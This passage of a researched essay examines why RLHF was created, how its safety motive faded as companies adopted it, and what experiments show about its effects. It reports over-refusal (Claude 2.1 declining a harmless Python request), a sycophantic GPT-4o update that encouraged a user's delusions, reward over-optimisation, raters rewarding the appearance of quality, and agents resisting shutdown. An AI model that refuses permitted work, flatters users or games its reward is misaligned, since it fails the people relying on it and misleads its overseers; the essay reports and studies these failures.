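In the 2018 interview he said he had started by asking what people could do now to affect the long-run course of civilisation. This led him to two dangers, that humanity might go extinct and that it might hand control to something with different aims. He expected machines to make most decisions eventually. He thought that if those machines were not trying to do what people want, the world would head in a bad direction and might be unable to turn back.

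In December 2021 he told the interviewer Daniel Filan that the risk of failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that accounted for the chance that the failure never happens. By default he pictured a gradual failure. He compared humanity to a rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing come of them and can never find out whom to hold accountable.

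He gave a 5% to 10% chance that within ten years AI would do most human tasks much faster than people, about 25% within twenty years and about 50% within forty. But once AI had doubled human productivity, he expected it to make human labour obsolete within roughly one to five years. On that view, most safety work has to be done early, because there would be little time for it later.

In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note on research to fund, Christiano named existential risk as the problem to address and asked for work that would advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general. He and his co-authors did not apply this test to RLHF in their papers on it.

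The difference has innocent explanations. The papers had between six and nine authors, who may not have agreed about catastrophe, and a paper on summarising Reddit posts doesn't need to discuss human extinction. Christiano wasn't hiding his views either, since the interviews were public. But a researcher who read all four papers would have found claim 1 in each and no explicit argument about catastrophe. Before other companies took up the technique, the founders had already published it without much of the motive behind it.

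### Whether persuasion was part of the plan

In 2023, after ChatGPT had made RLHF famous, Christiano explained why he had worked on it. Before 2017, he recalled, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to and many people in alignment thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they had little interest in the deeper problems that would appear if it worked. He also thought few people would be moved by a warning that RLHF would leave some speculative problem unsolved when nobody had built RLHF or observed the problem. He wanted to build it so that researchers could study how it fails and would have a reason to work on fixes. He first considered using simulated feedback, but his manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

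This is an early statement of the acceptance view, but in Christiano's account the success of RLHF would only remove an objection, and its failures would then draw attention to the deeper problem. A chatbot that delights its users therefore completes at most half of the plan, because researchers also have to notice where the method fails and conclude that the failures matter. Christiano also warned against vaguely associating progress on RLHF with progress on alignment.

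He was answering critics who thought his work had done more harm than good, so he had a reason to remember it as well planned. But his recollection of the technical purpose holds up well. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues described direct human feedback as prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and reported cutting the interaction required by roughly a factor of a thousand. This fits an effort to overcome an objection about cost. In the 2018 interview Christiano described his job as working out what abilities researchers would need to build aligned AI in five, ten or twenty years, and what to do now to get them. He then explained amplification. The safety reason that Ziegler and colleagues gave in 2019 follows the same plan.

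The evidence that Christiano meant to change minds is weaker. The closest the papers come is a sentence in which Stiennon and colleagues hoped their evidence would make machine-learning researchers pay closer attention to how training objectives affect the behaviour they want. They were certainly trying to influence the field, but about claim 1. In the 2018 interview, Christiano said that discussion of safety had grown faster than AI itself, that this did not necessarily lead to anything productive, and that it had annoyed some machine-learning researchers a little. Someone who believed this might well prefer building things to arguing, although he did not draw that conclusion in the interview.

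He and his colleagues did not say in any of the three papers he co-wrote that they were building RLHF so that others would take its failures seriously. Researchers seldom state such motives in technical papers, so the omission is only slight evidence against his account. He probably did hope to persuade people, but the documents from the time establish only that he saw RLHF as a first step towards supervising systems that people cannot judge unaided.

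### How far the founders were outsiders

The founders' worries put them outside the mainstream of their field, but they had mainstream credentials. Christiano had a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Berkeley. His co-authors in 2017 included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and their paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences. They also had money for computing and human raters. Training the larger summarisation model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, or one specialised processor running for most of a year, and raters spent thousands of hours on the comparisons.

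Their concern was much less established. In 2018 Christiano estimated that perhaps a few papers at the latest NeurIPS were specifically about getting AI to do what people want, up from almost none before. Researchers had only begun to discuss the special problems of systems that exceed human abilities, which are the subject of claim 2.

Their example is therefore of limited use to someone with an unpopular worry and no laboratory. In Latour and Woolgar's terms, the founders began with a good deal of credibility and did not have to earn all of it with RLHF. Someone without that advantage might build something equally useful and find that nobody adopts it. But the founders' standing does make the test cleaner in one respect. If other researchers took the technique and ignored claims 2 to 4, it can hardly have been because the people making the claims were unknown or unqualified. Those researchers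 may have found the claims unconvincing, or may have read only the papers and barely encountered them.

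## What later papers, textbooks and companies say the technique is for

The founders left much of their argument out of their technical papers, so people who adopted RLHF after 2022 had to find it elsewhere or do without it. The acceptance and decoupling views differ on whether these people came to cite claims 2 to 4 as reasons for their own work.

A product announcement, a history, a textbook, a law essay and two studies of the research literature cover a fair range of uses for the technique. These sources are hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the field holds any particular view.

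### The announcement of ChatGPT

When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the model with RLHF, using nearly the same method as Ouyang and colleagues. Trainers wrote the example answers as part of whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". A safety researcher and a product manager would both welcome these reductions, whether or not they had an opinion about superhuman AI.

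OpenAI acknowledged that the model sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, partly because reinforcement learning offered no source of truth to train against. The model was also too wordy, which OpenAI blamed on over-optimisation and on trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. These raters had rewarded the appearance of quality, as claim 2 predicts will happen on a larger scale. OpenAI presented the wordiness as a flaw in the current model and drew no conclusion about future ones. It cited Stiennon and colleagues and a later paper on over-optimisation. It did not cite the 2017 paper, and it described its method and the model's limitations without using the word "alignment".

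The people at OpenAI seem to have kept the founders' reasons. Their acknowledgements include Jan Leike, who had argued for claim 2 in 2018, and Ouyang and colleagues had discussed superhuman systems in a paper from the same company earlier that year.

How much an omission tells us about belief depends on how likely a believer would have been to raise the subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of people who believe claim 2 would mention it in a product announcement, and 1% of people who do not. If we had put the chance that a writer believes it at 50%, her silence changes that to

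(0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49

which is hardly a change. In an essay on the dangers of AI, where perhaps 80% of believers would mention it, the same calculation gives

(0.50 × 0.20) / (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.99) ≈ 0.17

So silence is informative only where we would expect a believer to speak, and most writing about RLHF is technical or commercial.

The omission is better evidence about what readers could learn from the announcement than about what its writers believed. Anyone who relied on it for an explanation of RLHF would not have learned claims 2 to 4.

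### A history and a textbook

Longer works on RLHF had more room to give the founders' reasons for it. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) write that RLHF makes language models "easier to use and more effective". They cite the 2017 paper for a version of claim 1, that human preferences can replace an explicit reward when one is hard to write.

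One history of RLHF goes back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to weigh how likely a good or evil is as well as how large it is. Jeremy Bentham later proposed a calculus of pleasures and pains, and Frank Ramsey quantified such ideas in 1931. Psychologists contributed the notion of reward from experiments on animal behaviour, and control engineers contributed methods for finding the best sequence of actions. RLHF combines these traditions. This history gives a good account of where the mathematics came from, and in it the safety researchers of the 2010s arrive late.

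Lambert and colleagues have worries of their own. Engineers developed these methods for problems with a definite measure of success, such as using as little energy as possible, but RLHF applies them to human values, which are vague and change over time. Companies also seldom released their reward models, so outsiders could not examine whose preferences the models encoded. Both problems already exist with ordinary chatbots. Lambert and colleagues also quote the 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues in which the founders stated claim 2, but they quote it on a different point, that the method will work with any ethical outlook given enough feedback. They respond that whoever builds the application must then say whose ethics it uses.

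Lambert, who later wrote the textbook on RLHF, is a useful case because he came to the technique as an adopter. He had a doctorate in robotics and built an RLHF team shortly after ChatGPT appeared. In his 2026 edition he treats the 2017 paper as the primary reference. He also passes on the founders' purpose, at least briefly, by noting that the 2018 paper turned reward models from a tool for reinforcement learning into a way of studying alignment.

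His case for RLHF is mostly about its effect on the product. He says it makes a model's answers warm, reliable and engaging. He answers people who dismiss this as "just style" by arguing that style affects how well readers take in information, and that good RLHF also raises scores on standard tests. He observes that companies now pursue many goals beyond "the original notion of alignment that motivated the invention of RLHF".

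Lambert also thinks fewer people now regard RLHF as mainly a safety technique. One reason is that early chatbots refused harmless requests. In 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to kill all the Python processes on a server, apparently because of the word "kill". Lambert cautions that such refusals also depend on how a company sets up its product, but users who encountered them could easily conclude that safety training made assistants unhelpful.

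His book only partly fits the decoupling view. He calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF. As an example of misalignment, he describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model encouraged a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". This is an extreme case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Lambert expects the consequences of such failures to grow as society comes to depend on language models, and alignment to become a more important goal of RLHF again.

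This roughly matches Christiano's hope that failures would direct attention to the problem behind them. But Lambert's forecast is much milder than claim 3, and someone who writes a textbook on RLHF has thought about it far more than most people who use it.

### How "alignment" changed its meaning

Lambert recalls that by 2023 a common phrase among people training open models was "instruction tuning is enough for alignment". Instruction tuning is the first of the three steps, in which a model imitates example answers. The phrase is plausible if alignment means behaving like ChatGPT, but it makes little sense when applied to claim 2, because imitating examples does not help people judge work that is beyond their ability.

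*LIMA*, a 2023 paper that Lambert discusses, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its first stage of training, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a fairly small set of examples would be enough for alignment. Lambert disagrees, and points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a model's scores on many tests of reasoning. The disagreement is over how much later training adds to a model's abilities, which has little to do with whether anyone can control the model.

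Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues complained of this kind of vagueness that year in *The Empty Signifier Problem*. Researchers concerned with present harms had a further objection. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe safety researchers as treating alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers as treating it as a problem of justice. An ethics researcher would ask whose interests the reward represents before asking whether the system pursues it faithfully. Some ethics researchers reject claim 4 outright because they think attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI already harms.

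The word "alignment" has also reached other disciplines. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, defines it for lawyers as "the science of getting AI models to conform to human values". He compares a model to a judge, who must apply past decisions to a case that nobody foresaw, and asks whether anyone can specify in advance how a decision-maker should act in a new situation. This is close to claim 1, and lawyers faced the difficulty long before AI. On claim 3, he cites newspaper reports of warnings by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and leaves readers to judge them. These warnings reached him through news coverage of famous people, independently of RLHF's technical success.

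In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue against tying safety so closely to existential risk, because doing so may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons and may lead people who doubt predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures. They still consider extreme risks important. If they are right, a researcher who wants safer systems has a reason to promote methods like RLHF without mentioning claims 3 and 4.

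| Document | What training on feedback is for | Position on the four claims | Sense of "alignment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Following instructions; groundwork for later methods | Claims 1 and 2 | Fitting a particular group's stated preferences |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Fewer harmful and untruthful answers | None stated | Word not used of the method |
| Lambert and colleagues, 2023 | Easier and more effective models | Claim 1; asks whose values count | Technical value alignment |
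| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Enforcing control over a model | Claim 3 is one concern among many | Grouped with safety and robustness |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2025 | One of several safeguards | Attribute claim 3 to safety researchers | Control for some, justice for others |
| Caputo, 2026 | Fitting models to human preferences | Claim 1 in legal form; reports claim 3 | Conforming to human values |
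| Lambert, 2026 | Better style and performance | Claim 1; expects harm to grow | Both the original and the broad sense |

The documents written outside OpenAI mostly present claim 3 as a view that other people hold or as one concern among several. This favours the decoupling view only slightly, because several of these authors were writing for purposes that gave them little occasion to argue for claim 3.

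### Companies that did not start with the worry

OpenAI and Anthropic are poor tests of whether adopting RLHF changes beliefs, because people already worried about AI alignment helped found or lead both companies before the technique succeeded. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek are better tests, because they adopted training on preferences or its successors without being organised around that worry.

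Lambert describes how such companies came to use RLHF. In early 2023 several small teams trained LLaMA, a language model from Meta, to imitate example conversations, many of them written by other models. The results resembled ChatGPT closely enough that many companies doubted they needed RLHF, which was also expensive, with budgets for human data of $100,000 to $1 million. In his account the companies that adopted RLHF early, such as Anthropic, came out ahead, and by late 2023 any developer who wanted to release a good model had to train it on preferences. The doubts had been about whether the method was worth the money, and competition resolved them without anyone having to consider claim 2.

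Meta put serious effort into the technique. Its Llama 2 models of 2023 went through five rounds of RLHF, and its researchers altered the loss for the reward model to

−log σ(r_a − r_b − m)

where σ is the function that turns a gap in rewards into a probability, and m is a margin that grows with the difference between the ratings people gave the two answers. With rewards of 2.1 and 1.0 and no margin, the loss is about 0.29, as in the earlier example. With a margin of 1, it rises to about 0.64, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. The reward model thus learns how much better people find an answer as well as which answer they prefer.

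An alignment researcher could want this improvement because it brings the reward closer to people's real preferences, and a product team could want it because users will like the chatbot more. Meta's next generation of models did very well on Arena, a website where users compare answers from anonymous models. Lambert attributes this to their personality, since they were more succinct and clever than their competitors. The engineers responsible had as much practical experience with RLHF as almost anyone, but we cannot learn from the training record whether they came to believe claims 2 to 4.

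Smaller teams needed something cheaper, and in May 2023 a group of researchers published Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It starts from the same objective as RLHF, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. The model that maximises this objective gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

so an answer gains probability over the starting model if its reward is high. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

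r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the preference formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on pairs of answers without building a reward model. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer ten times as probable as it was and the rejected answer a tenth as probable. The difference in rewards is then 0.1 × (2.30 + 2.30) = 0.46, which corresponds to a 61% chance that a rater picks the preferred answer. The loss has fallen from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.49.

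DPO had little effect for some months, until developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each step. Two open models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then showed that it could work well, and researchers published variations through much of 2024. Lambert classes it as a direct alignment algorithm, where "alignment" means only fitting a model to pairs of answers.

Many new teams also avoid paying human raters by using other AI models to choose between answers, or by downloading a reward model that someone else has trained. A company can therefore now do what people loosely call RLHF without any reinforcement learning or any human feedback of its own.

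Using DPO with preference data collected by others may weaken one route to the founders' argument. An engineer who trains a reward model and pays raters can watch the score rise while the answers get worse, and can see which answers fooled the raters. An engineer who uses DPO and other people's data sees less of this. Over-optimisation still happens, as Lambert notes, but there is no separate score to make it obvious.

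### Training with a program as the judge

Since late 2024, developers have put much of their effort into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which doesn't require preference data. Lambert and his colleagues coined the term in their work on the Tülu 3 models. In one of Lambert's examples, a model must add up the prime numbers below 20. A program finds the final answer in the model's response and awards 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model reached it. For programming problems, a program runs the model's code on a set of tests.

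The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In a common version, the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If 4 attempts out of 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore often select problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. They may then train on the same problems hundreds of times.

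Tülu 3 used RLVR as a finishing touch. It trained first on about a million example answers and about a million preference pairs, and then on only some 10,000 problems with verifiable answers. DeepSeek reversed the emphasis in its R1 model of January 2025:

1. It trained the model to imitate more than 100,000 filtered examples of reasoning.
2. It ran RLVR on reasoning problems until the model stopped improving.
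3. It collected about 800,000 good answers, three-quarters of them to reasoning problems, and trained the model on those.
4. It finished with reinforcement learning that combined verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences.

In Lambert's outline of this recipe, human preference is used in the last stage, where it helps to polish a model that has already learned to reason. DeepSeek used about 147,000 hours of processor time for the reinforcement learning, roughly 5% of what it had used for the model's initial training. By 2026 researchers were using up to 100,000 hours for a single experiment in scaling such training. Alibaba followed a similar recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models, and Mistral trained its first reasoning model, Magistral, with reinforcement learning on verifiable problems.

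Lambert observes that RLVR often suits developers better than earlier methods because it concerns a model's performance more than its behaviour. He expects people to look back on RLHF as the step that persuaded companies to invest in reinforcement learning for large language models. If he is right, RLHF's largest effect on the field may be on capability, which the founders did not give as their reason for working on it. The speed of the change to RLVR suggests that DeepSeek and Mistral wanted performance and had no particular attachment to human judgement. However, OpenAI had used RLVR first, for its o1 model, so a company's choice of the method is little evidence of what its leaders think of claims 2 to 4.

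RLVR also changes the evidence engineers see for claim 2. When a program can check the answer, a rater's fatigue or ignorance no longer limits the training, and an engineer who works only on such problems may reasonably wonder why the founders were worried. But a checker can miss errors too, as the easy tests in the study by Wen and colleagues did. Any set of tests that didn't check for the security hole our earlier reviewer missed would also miss it.

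Several developers, including Mistral, have dropped the KL penalty when training reasoning models. They want the model to explore more freely, and a checker is harder to fool than a reward model. The penalty was a precaution that even people who knew nothing of the founders' reasons used to take. Reasoning models still receive a good deal of RLHF, though, so the companies that train them still face the problem of imperfect human judgement.

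### Counting papers and co-authors

Two pairs of researchers have assembled larger samples of papers, which should be a better guide to the field than a handful of documents. One pair, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI that also mentioned safety, robustness or alignment. They found 2,666, added 117 by following references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after reading them. They ended their search on 1 November 2023.

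They sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, a long-standing concern in engineering. The smallest dealt with what they called undesirable behaviour, and its most cited examples were about whether an agent will accept correction and what happens if it can rewrite its own code. These topics are closest to the founders' worry about agents that resist being switched off. The group for a lack of control enforcement included a highly cited paper on using human feedback to make language models follow instructions, evidently the one by Ouyang and colleagues.

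So in peer-reviewed research, "AI safety" mostly meant something other than claims 2 to 4. But the search ended less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, too early to capture much of its effect on publications. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the discussion of advanced AI takes place. They excluded papers with no stated safety motive too, which removes people who used RLHF for other reasons.

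Roytburg and Miller worked on a larger scale, collecting 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, including the main ones in machine learning. They searched for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics, then used a language model to discard papers on other subjects. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. The papers with safety terms made up about 3.4% of the original collection.

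Even that small share overstates how many papers reflect the founders' concern. "Human feedback" was one of the search terms for safety papers, and the language model's instructions gave, as an example of safety research, a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content. A researcher who used RLHF to make a polite assistant could therefore count as a safety researcher without having heard of claim 2. The search terms also missed about 9% of known safety papers in a test, but that is too few to change the conclusion.

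Their main finding is that, among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined people in the same camp, either safety or ethics. The figure would be about 50% if authors had chosen partners at random from two groups of these sizes.

However, the division is less sharp than that percentage suggests. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were within their own group. All three percentages are consistent if the calculation left out authors who used terms from both lists, who made up 51% of the network. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected by at most five co-authorship links, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

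Neither count compares safety researchers with the rest of machine learning, which is the comparison needed to test the acceptance view. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed only safety papers, and Roytburg and Miller compared safety with ethics. A better test would follow researchers whose first papers on RLHF were about making a product work for several years after those papers. If the acceptance view is right, these researchers should be more likely than similar researchers who never worked on RLHF to later study scalable oversight or write with people who do.

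## Experiments: what the technique changes in a model

Lambert values RLHF mostly for its effects on a model's style and performance, whereas the founders wanted it to make models do what people intend. Experiments can help settle whether engineers are right to count the technique as an advance in capability. They can also show whether it already fails as claim 2 predicts, which matters because Christiano hoped that observed failures would persuade people unconvinced by warnings.

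Most of the experiments on capability date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are long out of date. The experiments are still a good record of what researchers could have learned about RLHF while they were adopting it.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained models they called InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions on OpenAI's website. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question-answering tasks, which are more common in researchers' tests because they are easier to score automatically.

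The contractors who rated the answers had passed a screening test on how well they recognised and handled sensitive material. For the main evaluation, they compared how the models answered prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences.

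GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because it had learned only to continue text, so the researchers also tested it with a prefix, a passage containing examples that prompted it to follow instructions. Two of them spent an hour each competing to find the best prefix. When GPT-3 was given the winning prefix, InstructGPT won 71% of the time.

In the formula for predicting preferences, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that one response is preferred to the other. Odds of 85 to 15 correspond to a difference of about 1.73, and odds of 71 to 29 to about 0.90. If the formula holds for these comparisons, a good prefix closed nearly half the reward gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without any training.

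The raters preferred the small InstructGPT model, which did what they asked, even though it was less able than the large GPT-3. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, the small model scored 55% and the large one scored 78%.

InstructGPT was also more truthful. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summaries, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. With a standard prompt, 25% of the largest GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 69% for the largest InstructGPT. When the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, GPT-3 scored 24% and InstructGPT fell to 32%, because it tended to give safe but uninformative answers.

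When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the two models differed little, and when the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was more toxic. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. RLHF had mainly made the model follow instructions, which is close to what the founders meant by alignment but well short of what most people would call safety.

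### The alignment tax

The training also made the models worse at some things. Ouyang and colleagues found that scores on several standard tests fell after RLHF. They reduced this alignment tax by adding a third term to the training objective:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ × average log π(x)

Here x is a piece of text from the model's initial training, and γ sets how much it matters that the model can still predict such text. The scores below are for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt.

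| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with the third term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The third term only partly fixed the problem. Even with it, the score on DROP without examples in the prompt fell from 27.5 to 15.2. In a test on the smallest model, raising the KL penalty to a hundred times its usual value instead did not restore the scores. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

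In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) looked for the same tax in models of up to 52 billion parameters. They reported that RLHF severely reduced the scores of their small models. Their two largest models scored higher after RLHF on tests without examples in the prompt and about the same on tests with examples, a result the researchers called an alignment bonus.

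Bai and colleagues found that RLHF helped when there were no examples in the prompt and made little difference when there were. Examples show a model what kind of answer somebody wants, so the bonus may have arisen because RLHF mainly teaches the model to work this out for itself.

They concluded that there was little reason to release a model without such training, since it would be harder to use and no more capable. Once the training improved models instead of making them less capable, a company could want it without accepting any claim about future AI.

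### New abilities and easier access to old ones

Suppose a student types a chemistry question into a language model that has had only its initial training. The model continues with four more questions, as if writing an exam paper. After RLHF, it gives the right answer. It seems to the student to have become much better at chemistry, but the original model might also have answered correctly if she had written her question as the first line of an answer key. We can test for this by trying to get the same performance from the original model with a better prompt or repeated attempts. If we succeed, the training has made an existing ability easier to use.

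Bai and colleagues came close to running this test. They took models that had already learned Python and gave them RLHF based on ordinary conversation, with almost no code. The large models then did somewhat better at writing short Python functions. Prompting the original model with a couple of examples of code worked slightly better still.

They also allowed each model up to 100 attempts at a problem. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

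1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. So if RLHF only makes a model succeed more often on problems it could already solve, the original model should nearly catch up given enough attempts. It did not catch up in this experiment, which could be a sign of new ability, but the result with the better prompt suggests that a poor description of the task was still limiting the original model.

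OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF more directly, using the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams with worked examples in the prompt. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Individual scores changed a good deal in both directions, with microeconomics falling from 90.0% to 76.7% and chemistry rising from 58.3% to 71.7%. Some of this is probably chance, since the microeconomics scores match 27 and then 23 right answers out of 30.

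OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's performance on exams came mainly from its initial training. It left out essay questions when it compared the model before and after RLHF, because a model trained to follow instructions has an advantage on them. The comparison therefore measured ability but excluded most of the gain in usability, which a student asking for help with an essay would have noticed at once.

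Before RLHF, GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer a probability of 80%, it was right about 80% of the time. After post-training, its probabilities were much less reliable. Someone relying on the model for medical advice might reasonably care more about calibration than about tone.

Researchers have also asked how much of RLHF's effect simpler training could achieve. *LIMA* (2023), the source of the superficial alignment hypothesis that Lambert disputes, trained a model on only 1,000 prompts with example answers. The prompts were diverse, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. If so few examples can turn a text predictor into an assistant, most of the assistant's knowledge must come from its earlier training as a text predictor.

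Critics accept the finding but doubt that it establishes the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that such studies show only that superficial methods can achieve some degree of alignment (in the broad sense), and leave open how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that nobody has precisely defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or a "subdistribution of formats". Some supporters of the hypothesis point out that a few examples are enough to adapt a model, while others cite changes to a few parameters or a well-designed prompt. These are different claims, so a critic can accept one and deny another.

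*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures how much information something contains by the length of the shortest program that produces it. With this definition, we can ask how much information we have to add before a model performs well, which is more useful than asking whether an ability is "in" the model. A one-line prompt adds very little information, far less than a million training examples may add.

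So engineers who credit RLHF with a gain in capability are right in the sense that users could do more with a model. But RLHF added little to what a skilled person could already get out of the same model, at least for the models of 2022 and 2023. (RLVR, which trains models at length on difficult problems, may well be different.) GPT-3 often failed to do what its user wanted, and users who get a useless answer usually blame the model's intelligence. When RLHF fixed this failure, it improved alignment in the founders' original sense, on tasks that people can judge, but to almost everyone the model seemed to have become cleverer.

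### Safety scores that follow capability

The opposite mistake is to credit safety research with improvements that come from capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on standard safety tests with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with capability and with the amount of computation used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety. The paper proposes defining safety research as work on goals that can be separated empirically from general capability. Christiano had asked for something similar in his note on what research to fund.

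Applying this standard to RLHF requires comparisons in which the underlying model stays the same, and some of the best-known results don't come from such comparisons. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was also a more capable model. Its results on TruthfulQA are better evidence. GPT-4 was only slightly more truthful than GPT-3.5 before RLHF and much more truthful afterward. Its average exam score hardly changed, so the improvement can't be due to a general rise in capability.

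RLHF therefore contributed something to safety. But people know the right answer to every question on TruthfulQA, so success there supports claim 1 and is not evidence about what will happen when nobody knows the right answers.

### Over-optimisation when the raters are never wrong

Not every failure of RLHF supports claim 2, either. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that developers could solve with better RLHF from limitations that require another method. For example, a company can give shorter shifts to raters who choose badly because they are tired, but that won't help if no rater could judge the work however hard she tried. Claim 2 is about the second kind of failure.

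The paper appeared eight months after ChatGPT and has 32 authors, most of them at universities. This is some sign that RLHF's success drew academic attention to its limits, as Christiano had hoped, although several of the authors already worked on AI safety.

Over-optimisation is partly a fixable problem. Measuring it with people is expensive, because they must repeatedly judge the true quality of the answers during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to judge 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these judgements. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

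They did this in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model went on rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

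where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly it begins to do harm. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (values invented for illustration), the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2. By the time d is 4 it is back to zero, which is where it started.

For best-of-n we can also work out how much selection this involves, because the divergence is

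KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

At the peak, d is 2, so the divergence is 4 and n is about 150. Picking the best of about 150 answers would give the best result, and picking from more would give a worse one. Gao and colleagues arrived at their formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has log d in place of the second d, and its curve rises and falls similarly.

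Larger reward models and more data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise the score at a given distance from the starting model, so its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits newer methods such as DPO. The study measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, so its results reflect any biases GPT-4 has. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found a precise law for how the damage depends on the amount of preference data, and takes up that problem, but developers still can't simply look up how many comparisons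 they need.

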